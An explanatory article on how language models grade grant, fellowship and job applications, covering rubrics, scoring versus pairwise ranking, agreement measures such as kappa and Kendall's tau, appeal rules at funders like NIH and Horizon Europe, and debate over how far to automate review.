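# Grading Applications and Appeals with Language Models: Consistency Among Automated Judges and Human Review of Disputed Decisions

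## How language models grade applications, and what an appeal is

Large language models are computer programs trained on very large collections of text to produce text in response to written instructions. Research funders, universities and employers have begun to use them to grade applications, rank them and, in some schemes, select which to reject. For example, *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Spanish foundation La Caixa uses models to find research proposals with little chance of success, and people then quickly check those proposals to catch the models' mistakes. Models are attractive mostly because they can handle large numbers of applications. Expert review is slow and expensive, and experts often disagree with one another.

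A *model judge* is a language model instructed to grade a text against stated criteria. The *rubric* consists of the written criteria and a description of what earns each grade. A *panel* is several model judges, or several runs of the same one, whose grades an organisation combines. The *cut-off* is the score or rank below which an application fails. An *appeal* is an applicant's request, on stated grounds, to reconsider the decision.

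### From submission to result

The Summer Undergraduate Research Fellowship at Purdue University in Indiana received about 3,000 applications for 2026. *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes how the programme's office handled them. Each application passes through most of the stages of an automated scheme.

The eligibility check comes first and needs no language model. Staff set fixed conditions, including a grade average of at least 3.2, a minimum age of 18 and a statement of purpose of at least 450 words. The check eliminated three in five applicants before anyone judged the quality of what they wrote, leaving about 1,200 applications. A mistake at this stage, such as a wrong grade average in the database, is factual and can be settled with a document.

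A script then sent each remaining statement to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with a prompt (written instructions to the model) that contained the whole rubric. The rubric has six criteria worth 0 to 3 points each, for a maximum of 18. On the initiative criterion, an applicant whose interest in science goes no further than coursework gets 0. One activity outside required courses earns 1, networking or a competitive application earns 2, and seeking out opportunities beyond the home institution earns 3. A student who describes only the campus robotics club would therefore get 1, but she could get 3 if she added a sentence about the summer she spent in another university's laboratory.

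The office arrived at these descriptions by trial and error. Its older rubric, written for human graders, listed qualities such as "contagious enthusiasm", and the model did substantially better once the rubric described things a reader can observe in the text. Model judges seem to need a rubric in other settings too. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a study of examination marking, found that scores rose and judges agreed less without one. In that study, though, nearly all of the rubric's effect came from the official answer, and a fellowship application has no official answer.

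For each criterion, the model had to give a score and a written reason, with points for and against and short quotations from the statement. The prompt also included about three example statements at each of three levels (high, medium and low), with the programme coordinator's scores. The office revised the prompt until the model's scores on these examples matched the coordinator's. This is a weak test because the office used the same examples to tune the prompt and to check it. Aggarwal and colleagues did not systematically compare the model's scores with human scores on the other statements.

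The grades then have to be combined into a single figure. Purdue added up the six scores, so a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. A funder can also combine repeated grades of the same text. Thelwall and colleagues ran six freely downloadable models on 2,267 applications to two British research councils. They put each application to their main model ten times, in slightly different wordings, and averaged the scores. Because a model's output varies by chance, the average holds more information than one answer. For example, four 4s and a 5 average 4.2, which puts a proposal slightly ahead of one that gets 4 every time. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate method, a council of five model personas, each with a deliberate slant, such as a cost analyst or a methodological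 sceptic. The personas review a proposal separately and rank one another's reviews blind, and another model merges the results.

Raw scores from a model are a poor basis for a pass mark. In one engineering call, human reviewers gave a mean score of 4.37 on a six-point scale, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) of 0.82. Google's Gemma 3 27B, the best of the six models, gave a mean of 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a pass mark of 4 would fail about a third of the applications on the human scores and about one in a hundred on the model's. Thelwall and colleagues therefore used only the model's ranking of the applications.

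At Purdue, the coordinator went through the results in order of total score and flagged promising applicants. No cut-off removed anyone automatically. But the review took about four hours for 1,200 applicants, or 12 seconds each, and the statements ran from about 500 to 2,000 words. The coordinator can hardly have reread most of them, and relied on the quotations to check scores quickly. In such a scheme, a low total may work much like a cut-off.

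The last step is the notice to the applicant, and its content limits what an appeal can contain. An applicant who receives only a total score cannot show that the judge overlooked part of the proposal. In Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, applicants receive a letter with the result and a report on the proposal's strengths and weaknesses, according to *Horizon Europe proposal evaluation process*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED).

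### Scoring, comparing and ranking

Purdue asked its model to score one text at a time. An organisation can instead show the model two texts and ask which is better, or give it a list to rank. Computer scientists call these methods pointwise, pairwise and listwise, and *InsertRank* (2025) defines the terms.

Scoring is cheap because each application needs only one run, and Purdue paid $25 for its 1,200 statements. It also gives a reason for each criterion and allows comparison between groups of applications that different panels have read. Its weakness is that it separates close cases poorly. *A new approach to grant review assessments* (Gallo, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) gives an invented example in which sixteen human reviewers give two proposals the same average rating, yet all prefer the same proposal when asked. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of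 medical research, nevertheless tells its reviewers not to compare applications with each other.

Comparison suits a different need. Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, worked with proposals for time on three neutron-scattering instruments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compare every proposal with every other in the same round. The prompt told the model to summarise both proposals, compare them, give its reasoning and only then name a winner or a tie. To turn wins and losses into an order they used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula that gives each proposal *i* a strength *s* and sets the chance that *i* beats *j* at

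s_i / (s_i + s_j).

So a proposal of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 three times out of four. A computer searches for the strengths that make the observed results most probable, then ranks the proposals by strength.

The drawback is the number of pairs, which is N(N − 1)/2 for N applications. Fifty proposals make 1,225 pairs, which would cost under $6 at the $0.0046 per pair that Ding and colleagues paid. Purdue's 1,200 statements would make 719,400 pairs and cost about $3,300 at the same rate. Most pairs can be skipped, though. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) ranked research papers by pairwise comparison and recovered a good ranking from less than 2% of all pairs.

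It is less clear whether comparison is also more accurate. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and 51 lawyers judged them by rubric or by comparison. The lawyers put the higher-level answer ahead 66.9% of the time when comparing and 54.2% of the time when scoring by rubric, while guessing would give 50%. Eight model judges also did better with comparison. But the better answers were also longer, and in a follow-up the researchers estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for them was associated with length. That may be fair, since thorough legal work tends to be long, but it could also mean that comparison rewards padding.

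When a language model compares two texts, it may pick a winner even if neither is better, as results from Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) suggest. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, they rewrote the losing text of a pair to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering, without improving it. The verdict then flipped in about 35% of cases when models compared the texts, but in only 9% when they scored them. When two texts were equally good by design, the models gave them identical scores in 85 to 93% of cases but declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of comparisons. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar problem when comparisons were repeated. Models still picked a winner between texts with nearly equal scores, and often picked a different one the next time. Comparisons can also bring out small differences that scores hide. Both effects matter near a cut-off, where neighbouring applications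 differ least.

Comparisons can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. But they depend less on how generously a model uses the scale, which may change when the supplier updates the model. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) uses the resulting ranking only to find the borderline papers that deserve another human reviewer.

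Ranking a whole list at once lets the judge compare all the texts. A judge that scores texts in isolation cannot detect that the top two entries duplicate each other, a weakness that *RLPO* (2026) points out in work on ranking long lists of reviews. But when a whole list is ranked, the order of two texts may depend on which others are in the list. People also find long lists hard to rank, and Gallo and colleagues asked their reviewers to rank only their top six. The method probably suits a shortlist better than a pool of thousands.

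### Consistency, agreement and validity

Self-consistency is how often a judge gives the same text the same grade when asked again. Agreement between judges is how closely their grades match, after allowing for chance. Validity is whether the grade measures the quality it is meant to measure. People often treat evidence of one as evidence of another. A judge that rejects every application is perfectly self-consistent, and two such judges never disagree, but their verdicts carry no information about the applications.

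Real cases are similar but less extreme. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges on pairs of chatbot answers. The most repeatable of those they re-tested, Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeating its verdicts, but it also had the strongest position bias. When every pair was shown in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would do so 50% of the time.

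Agreement between judges can mislead in the same way. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, had several models grade Swedish medical fellowship proposals from 1994. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the models' overall scores correlated at 0.34 with each other and at 0.22 with the human reviewers' scores. Part of the gap may be noise in the human scores, since each model score was an average of five, which reduces noise. But the models may also share tendencies that the reviewers lack, and adding models with the same tendencies would raise agreement without improving the grades.

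Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply the distinction in two steps. They first check whether a judge's measurements stay consistent under trivial changes to the prompt, such as typing errors and extra line breaks. They compare the judge with people only if the measurements do.

Validity is the hardest of the three to test because applications have no answer key. One approach is to build texts of known quality, as Yang and colleagues did. Ding and colleagues instead counted the publications that came out of accepted proposals, and found that neither the human nor the model ranking clearly separated the productive proposals from the rest. Rejected proposals never got instrument time, so nobody knows what they would have produced. Most studies use human experts' grades as the standard, so they measure agreement with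 experts, who can be wrong.

### Kappa, rho and tau

Raw agreement is the share of applications on which two judges give the same verdict. It flatters judges who reject most of what they see, because they will often coincide by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is how often the two verdicts would match by luck alone, given how often each judge uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

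Suppose two judges each reject 80% of applications. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would reject 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pool and both would keep 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance alone gives 68% agreement. An observed agreement of 85% then yields (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53. With 200 applications the verdicts would look like this:

| | Judge B rejects | Judge B keeps | Total |
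|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A rejects | 145 | 15 | 160 |
| Judge A keeps | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Each judge shortlists 40 applications, but only 25 are on both lists. An applicant on one judge's shortlist has a three in eight chance of being left off the other's, even though the judges agree on 85% of applications.

*Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's verdicts with a selection committee's on 959 Indian research proposals. The two agreed on 71.7%. Given how many proposals each rejected, they would have agreed on about 58% by chance, so the published figures give a kappa of 0.33. A model that rejected every proposal would have agreed with the committee 66.3% of the time, because the committee rejected that share, but its kappa would have been zero.

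When one verdict dominates, kappa can be low even though the judges agree on most cases. If two judges each reject 95% of applications and agree on 92%, chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, and kappa falls to about 0.16. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa because its human checks used deliberately lopsided data. Kappa is safest to read beside the full table of verdicts. It should also cover the same cases as the raw agreement figure it is compared with. On one of their test sets, Norman and colleagues report raw agreement of 79 to 85% and kappas of 0.38 to 0.51, but the raw figures exclude pairs that people had called ties, so the correction for chance does not explain the whole difference.

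The usual measures of agreement between two rankings are Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau. Both run from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). Spearman's rho uses the difference *d* between an application's positions in the two rankings. With *n* applications and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). Kendall's tau is the share of application pairs that the judges order alike minus the share that they order differently, so (1 + tau)/2 is the proportion of pairs in the same order.

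Suppose one judge ranks five applications A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four applications differ by one place, so Spearman's rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The judges agree on the order of eight of the ten pairs, so Kendall's tau is 0.6. They choose the same winners if there are two awards, but different winners if there is only one. A correlation over the whole list does not show whether the disagreements change who wins.

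In the British study, tau between Gemma 3 27B and the average human reviewer was between 0.15 and 0.22, which means the model put 57 to 61% of pairs in the same order as the reviewers, compared with 50% expected by chance. Neither tau nor rho detects severity, a judge's tendency to grade everything lower or higher than others do, because taking a point off every grade doesn't change the order. Both are also unstable on very short lists. The legal study had only three levels to rank for each task, and its mean rho was 0.908 for comparison and 0.150 for rubrics. That gap looks much larger than the one between 66.9% and 54.2%, which were calculated from the same lawyers' judgments.

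### Appeals and routine human review

An applicant can appeal on procedure, claiming that the process went wrong, or on merit, claiming that the grade is mistaken even though everyone followed the process. Research funders generally hear only procedural appeals. NIH accepts an appeal letter on four grounds: reviewer bias, a conflict of interest, a lack of the right expertise in the review group, and a factual error that could have substantially altered the outcome. Its institute for allergy and infectious diseases, NIAID, says that a difference of scientific opinion is not a ground for appeal. NIH's *2.4.2 Appeals of Initial Scientific Review* also excludes appeals against the funding decision.

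European rules are similar. Article 30 of the Horizon Europe Regulation allows a review of procedure but not of merit, and EIT Manufacturing's *Appeal and redress procedure* (2022) restates this rule for its own applicants. Eureka's *Eurostars redress procedure guidelines* (2026), which cover an international scheme for company research, give the leader of a rejected consortium 12 days to submit a request. The reviewers then consider only the original application, so new evidence does not help.

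The line between procedure and merit is less clear than these rules suggest. If a model judge writes that a proposal has no data management plan when the plan is on page nine, that is a factual error, and NIH's grounds would cover it if a human reviewer had made it. If the judge quotes the plan and calls it thin, the applicant has only a difference of opinion. NIH's wording refers to bias and error in peer reviewers, and it does not settle whether a badly worded prompt or a file conversion that lost a page counts as a flaw in the process, though it seems hard to argue that these should not count. Courts can examine the substance of a decision somewhat further. The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court (Ninth Chamber)* (2026), on a rejected Horizon Europe proposal and a refused evaluation review, dealt among other things with manifest error of assessment, meaning an obvious mistake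 of judgment.

Human review differs from both kinds of appeal in that a person with power to change the outcome examines the application whether or not anyone has complained. Purdue's coordinator did this, and so do the people who check La Caixa's proposed rejections. Only applicants who know they can appeal and have grounds to do so can use an appeal, whereas the organisation chooses which applications go to routine review. If people read only the applications the model has let through, they will not find false rejections, which are rejected applications that the full human process would have selected. Nagarajappa and colleagues make this point about early screening, where excluded proposals are not considered again.

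Applicants can also respond to reviewers' comments before there is a decision to appeal. *Pilot on Right-to-react (rebuttal)*, from Austria's research funding agency FFG, describes a trial in four Horizon Europe calls. Applicants saw the experts' comments, without names or scores, and could correct misunderstandings before the experts agreed on a joint view. They could still use the formal complaint procedures afterwards.

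### When one applicant's gain is another's loss

When applications are judged against a pass mark, the decision on one doesn't affect the others, at least while the budget lasts. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system the researchers built to help officials in Portugal check about 80,000 claims for the cost of energy-saving home improvements. A model reads the invoices, and the system sends any mismatch with the claim form to a person. If an official misread an invoice, the agency can pay that claim without changing any other decision. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4% after officials began using the system. The researchers take this as a sign of fewer mistakes, though a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

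When the number of awards is fixed, one applicant's successful appeal can take an award from another. Ding and colleagues note that a laboratory with limited instrument time has to rank its proposals however good they all are. For example, a funder might receive 200 applications for 40 awards. The applicant in 45th place appeals, and a second reading lifts her to 38th. Everyone from 38th to 44th place moves down one, so the applicant who was 40th is now 41st, though he made no mistake. The funder can withdraw his award, find money for a 41st, or hold back all the awards until the appeals are over.

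The second reading also has to use the same scale as the first. Women TechEU, a European scheme for start-ups led by women, tells applicants on its *Appeal Submitted* page that the outcome of a re-evaluation replaces the old score without any adjustment, to save time. That is risky if the second reader is more generous than the first, especially where scores are close together. With scores as tightly bunched as Gemma's in the engineering call, an extra 0.3 points would move an average application past roughly a third of the applications. A second reader who compared the application with others near the cut-off would avoid most of this problem, because any generosity would apply to those applications too.

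## Three views on how much of the decision to give to models

The rules on appeals matter more when a model has done the grading, because an appeal may then be the first time a qualified person reads the application. People disagree about how much of the decision to give to models, and there are three main views. The most permissive is that models may grade applications while people hear the appeals. A more common view is that models may sort applications or give a second opinion, but people should decide. The strictest is that a qualified person must judge every application. Much of the evidence in this debate comes from the review of conference papers, which describe finished work, whereas grant proposals describe work not yet done.

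### Models grade and people hear the appeals

The first argument for this view is the rise in applications. Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon, who directs the Research on Research Institute, gathered figures from 12 research funders for an article in *Nature*. Applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* The increase ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. A 57% rise gives reviewers 57% more to read and, if the number of awards stays the same, lowers a 20% success rate to about 13%. Applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British funder, rose by more than 80% in seven years, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens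 up grant proposal data to explore using AI*.

The rise began soon after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Wilsdon thinks generative AI probably accounts for a significant part of it, though he and Rees accept that nobody can yet establish the connection. Salmon (2026), in *The challenges of grant assessment reform*, also points to tighter finances, which leave fewer opportunities in some areas and put researchers under more pressure to win certain grants. Application numbers may settle if tight budgets are the cause, but they may keep climbing if the cause is software, because AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps) can now write and submit an application at almost no cost.

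Human reviewers are also less reliable than their standing suggests. In *Rubrics, Not Vibes*, Turner (2026) describes reviewing 18 grant proposals for two funders and doubting the result. He knows that his scores shifted with a proposal's place in the pile, the time since his last meal and how much coffee was left in his cup. Turner quotes the psychologist Michael Inzlicht, who had the same doubts after assessing 200 job applications. Inzlicht writes that if the AI had a well-written rubric, "I'm pretty sure AI would do a better job than I would." A model can grade each application in a separate run against the same rubric, so hunger and the order of the pile can't affect the grade, though grades may still vary between runs for other reasons.

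Turner's best point is that the right comparison for a model is the median reviewer, who is tired and overcommitted. Critics tend to compare it with a careful expert who engages with the work. But if the model does better than the median reviewer, applicants gain even if it falls well short of that expert.

But Turner does not want models to decide. He would leave judgments of novelty, feasibility and unusual ideas to people, and have reviewers submit their own assessment before they see the model's. An editor could then look into any large gap between the two.

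As evidence, he cites Booeshaghi, Luebbert and Pachter, who compared a model's assessments with those of human reviewers across 16,087 manuscripts from the journal *eLife*. When both had judged the same result, they agreed 81% of the time and disagreed outright 0.7% of the time. These figures support automated grading less than they appear to. If reviewers accept most of the results in a manuscript, a model that accepted everything would also agree with them most of the time. Agreement was also lowest on claims that rested on inference or speculation, which are common in grant proposals because the work hasn't been done yet.

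The last argument for this view is that it saves human time for the cases that need it. Suppose three reviewers each spend two hours on every one of 1,000 applications, for a total of 6,000 hours. If a model grades them all instead, and experts spend ten hours on each of 100 appeals, the human time falls to 1,000 hours, and each disputed case gets four more hours of human attention than before.

That only works if applicants can appeal on merit. Most research funders allow appeals only on procedure, and under those rules no expert would ever judge the merit of a rejected proposal. An organisation that wanted to work this way would have to offer a broader appeal than NIH or Horizon Europe does now.

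Even researchers who see a use for model grades would rarely rely on them alone. Thelwall and colleagues mention three possible exceptions: emergency funding, grants too small to justify the cost of expert review, and perhaps calls where the funder would otherwise draw lots. Some funders already choose at random among proposals that pass a quality threshold, and using grades that agree with experts slightly more often than chance should lead them to slightly better proposals. However, a lottery gives every proposal above the threshold the same chance, while a model may make the same mistake about the same kind of proposal every year.

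The exception for small grants has already met resistance. CRANE, a British cyber security research network supported by UKRI, used AI to reject half the applications to one call before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). The call, *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*, offered awards of up to £50,000. Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reports that CRANE promised to redo the review after a backlash.

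### Models sort or advise, and people decide

Most organisations that have commented publicly take this middle position. UKRI lists "the centrality of human judgment" among its principles. It is starting with a retrospective trial that will compare people's decisions on past applications with what AI would have concluded. Meanwhile, it is testing triage by its own staff, who remove some applications before full review. *Fair or Flawed?* (Sikimić, 2025) recommends adding AI to the standard process while leaving reviewers free to override it and letting applicants respond to reviews.

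This view covers two jobs with different risks: advising reviewers and triaging applications. A reviewer can ignore a model's bad advice because they have the application in front of them, but a mistake in triage may get an application rejected before any expert sees it. La Caixa deals with this by having two people check each proposed rejection. Agents4Science, a conference for papers written by AI, had no such check. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that three models scored the papers, and the 79 with an average of at least 4.0 went on to human experts. The experts could not see the models' reviews, which kept their opinions independent, but they read only papers that the models had passed, so they could not find any that had been wrongly rejected.

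Triage also becomes less useful as weak applications become rarer. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports figures from Rees and Wilsdon showing that 5% of applications fell below the quality threshold in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018. At the 2025 rate, triage that removed only the applications below the threshold would save reviewers little time, while triage that removed half of all applications would reject many that reviewers would have considered good enough to fund.

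Rees and Wilsdon fear that funders will soon face "largely arbitrary choices" among polished proposals. A model that reads the same text has the same problem. Rees and Wilsdon want funders to give more weight to applicants and their past work, using AI to compare publication impact, collaborations, range of methods and career path, and to shortlist people whose record fits what they say in the application.

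This risks rewarding people for having won before, as the Research on Research Institute itself warns. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) cites a 2018 study of Dutch research funding that compared early-career applicants with nearly identical review scores on either side of the funding threshold. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners gained more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers, partly because the losers were less likely to apply again. The study did not find that research achievements made possible by the first grant explained the gap. A shortlist based on track record would therefore partly reflect past luck, whether a model or a committee drew it up.

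The most detailed case for using models as advisers comes from Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*. This Stanford University funder receives more than 70 letters of interest a year. Generalist reviewers shortlist about 15 for specialists to examine more closely. The staff built AI agents that analysed each proposal and then made more than a thousand pairwise comparisons. The ranking took two days and cost about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual first round. On more than 200 past applications, the agents did about as well as the generalists at identifying the proposals the organisation eventually funded.

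That is a good result, particularly since the test favours the generalists, who helped decide which proposals could reach the funding stage. But the test cannot show whether the other proposals the agents liked were missed opportunities or mistakes. The agents also reviewed literature for each proposal, and if they searched the web, they could have found news of past awards. For now the $200 is mostly an extra cost, because Stanford Impact Labs still has people review every proposal. The AI reports seem to have helped most with borderline proposals, where they raised points reviewers had not flagged, and with finding suitable specialists for the second round.

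The main worry about advice from models is that reviewers will rely too heavily on it. Turner calls this "the laziness factor", where a reviewer asks a model for a proposal's strengths and weaknesses and never reads the proposal properly. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. Turner's rule that reviewers commit to their own view first should help, but it also loses most of the time the model could save.

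Some evidence suggests that reviewers do not simply follow the AI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave each of 22,977 conference papers one AI review alongside at least two human ones. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that about one in seven of the committee members and chairs who responded to the organisers' survey said the AI review had changed their evaluation, while more than half said it had not. About half agreed that the AI reviews found problems that human reviewers would have missed. These are self-reports, though, and reviewers may not notice how an AI review affects their judgment.

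### A qualified person judges every application

In *AI is not a peer, so it can’t do peer review*, Bhardwaj (2026) objects on principle to AI doing peer review. A peer not only detects errors but also knows the disputes in her field, cares whether a finding is true and can be persuaded. AI tools "do not wrestle; they process", in a phrase that Turner quotes. They can produce something that reads like a referee's report, but they have no stake in the answer.

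Turner accepts part of this but replies that few real reviewers live up to the description. The argument is also stronger in some settings than in others. Reviewing an ambitious physics proposal may well require someone who knows what physicists are arguing about, but a reviewer probably doesn't need that kind of knowledge to apply a criterion in Purdue's rubric, such as whether an undergraduate has sought out research experience beyond the home campus.

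A more practical argument is about responsibility. Thelwall and colleagues point out that British research councils design the process but largely leave the outcome to academic reviewers and panel members. If models replaced the reviewers, the councils would become responsible for the decisions. They would have to look for bias and side effects themselves, and convince the government and researchers that the money still goes to the right places. Having a named official sign off every rejection would satisfy few critics unless the official had the time and knowledge to disagree with the model.

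Applicants also need reasons that they can contest. News coverage of La Caixa's scheme in Science|Business includes a common objection, that language models cannot explain why they made a decision. Models can write explanations, as Purdue's did, but it is much harder to establish whether the written reason produced the score. That is sometimes true of human reviewers too. For an appeal, it may be enough that the reason includes a specific claim that someone can check against the application.

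Many of the reasons that models give are generic. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, generated AI reviews of 60 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in the reviews by Anthropic's Claude for 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared for fewer than 1% of papers. An applicant can do little with a criticism that would fit any proposal. Baumann and colleagues conclude that today's AI systems should not write paper reviews. Future systems, they argue, must at a minimum preserve the variety of opinion among reviewers and be difficult for authors to game. Even then, they add, the research community would have to decide who is accountable when a review goes wrong.

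Thelwall and colleagues suggest that human experts may be more open than models to proposals on an emerging challenge, such as a new virus, and may consider the wider health of a field, for instance by supporting promising young researchers. They also worry that the political priorities of a model's makers could influence funding for sensitive topics. Sikimić rejects full automation, arguing that science needs diversity and exploration and that what researchers value changes over time.

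But human panels are often cautious too. Trattner and LaRosa imagine a researcher who wants to study how AI news systems serve a language with few speakers. There is no dataset, no agreed measure of success and no partner organisation. A rival proposes to study an English-language system and already has data, measures and preliminary results. A panel could reasonably call the rival's project more feasible, and if panels keep doing so, nobody will study how these systems serve the smaller language. Human reviewers can take a chance on such a project, but they won't necessarily do so.

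The biggest difficulty for this view is finding enough reviewers. One answer is distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications. UKRI's pilot cut the time from deadline to decision by 53% to 65%, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. But applicants are also competitors, so a funder has to guard against reviewers who mark their rivals down.

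Funders can also limit demand. Science Europe's *Research evaluation in the era of AI* reports that twenty organisations at a workshop in Brussels in September 2026 said they were using or exploring measures such as early screening, caps on application numbers and restrictions on resubmission. So the rise in applications is a good reason to change the process, but it does not by itself show that models should do the grading.

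### When models write for models

Applicants now write with the same kinds of models that funders might use to grade them. At a June 2026 seminar covered in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026), Rees said that with agents on both sides, the system would "measure how well agents simulate what funders have previously rewarded". The reasoning is that models learn from past papers and grants, so their drafts resemble work that funders have already supported. If model judges prefer such drafts, the next round of awards will look more like the last, and later drafts will imitate those awards.

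There is fairly good evidence that the drafts do move in this direction. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied awards from NIH and the US National Science Foundation (NSF), along with confidential proposals from two large universities. They used word patterns to estimate how much of each abstract a model had rewritten, and ranked the abstracts by distinctiveness, meaning how far their content was from what the same agency had funded the year before. For the same researcher, an increase in model use from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 percentile points for NSF awards and about 4 for NIH awards.

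Smoother wording does not seem to explain this, because the average distance barely changed when the researchers had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021. But people may use a model more often when their project is already conventional, and Qian and colleagues present their results as associations, not effects.

At NIH, the same increase in model use was associated with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher, but at NSF there was no significant link. Qian says in Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026) that, as far as he knows, both agencies rely on human reviewers. He speculates that NIH reviewers may favour incremental projects that promise several publications, and that a model helps applicants write that kind of proposal. If so, human reviewers can reward conformity without model judges, and keeping humans in charge would not be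 enough to prevent the narrowing that Rees fears.

Model judges could still make it worse, because they seem to rate text written by models more highly. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés from before the spread of generative AI and had several models produce new versions. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. If a candidate with a human-written résumé had a 20% chance, one who used the employer's model would have a 25% to 32% chance. Telling the judge to ignore who wrote the résumé, or adding the votes of smaller models, reduced the preference by 17% to 63% but did not remove it. The models tested are now at least a generation old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

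*LLM-REVal* (2025) found a similar pattern with research papers. Model reviewers scored papers written by models 0.14 to 0.33 points higher than matched papers by people. The researchers then showed the 15 pairs in which the model-written paper had the largest advantage to people with graduate training in computer science. With two judgments per pair, these readers preferred the human-written paper in 17 of 30 judgments (56.7%) and the model-written one in 10 (33.3%). With so few judgments, the difference could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that people shared the models' preference.

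Applicants can exploit this. Baumann and colleagues gave a model each paper with its AI review and asked for a rewrite. AI reviewers then scored the papers 0.45 points higher on average, although the changes were cosmetic. Most conferences permit this because they let authors use AI to improve their writing. *Review Arcade* (2026) relates the problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. A model's grades could therefore track quality well on old applications but less well once applicants know that a model will read them, which UKRI's retrospective trial will not be able to detect.

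### The questions of fact that divide the views

Part of this disagreement is about values. Bhardwaj would presumably not change his mind even if a model matched an expert panel exactly, because he thinks people who care about the answer should judge research. Others are waiting for evidence. Jacobson (2025), in *AI peer review needs to be peer-reviewed*, wants experiments before anyone adopts AI in peer review, and reports a poll of just under 350 physicists in which 41% were positive about its use and 37% were negative.

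1. Are model judges consistent? Equal treatment is the main attraction of letting models grade. A model that gives the same proposal a 4 on Monday and a 5 on Tuesday has the fault that Turner finds in himself. This matters less if the model only advises, because a reviewer can weigh its grade against other opinions.

2. Do more judges help? More judges are little use if they all make the same mistakes. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviews of the same paper resembled one another more than human reviews did. If models tend to overlook the same things, a second opinion should come from a person.

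3. Do their grades match those of experts? Verma and colleagues asked six OpenAI models to review 137 papers from a 2017 conference that accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly all of them, and the other two, including GPT-5, accepted about two thirds. Using only the ranking gets round such leniency, but triage also needs the ranking to be right near the cut-off.

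4. Do they read the evidence? A judge could agree with experts fairly often by rewarding fluent prose and fashionable topics, and still overlook the plan on page nine. If its stated reasons do reflect what the application contains, the complaint that applicants have nothing to contest loses much of its force.

5. Do appeals catch the errors? Anyone who would let models grade alone needs the answer to be yes. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 30 applicants. If a fifth of them appeal, about the share of applicants who did so in the Portuguese energy scheme, and every one of those appeals succeeds, 24 good applications stay rejected. People with strong cases may appeal more often than that, but many will not know that they have one.

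## What happened when funders let models screen applications

Many wrongly rejected applicants may never appeal, so it matters whether anyone checks a model's choices before the rejections go out. At the la Caixa Foundation in Barcelona, two people review every proposal the software flags for rejection. At CRANE, the British cyber security network, software rejected half the proposals to a 2026 call before anyone read them.

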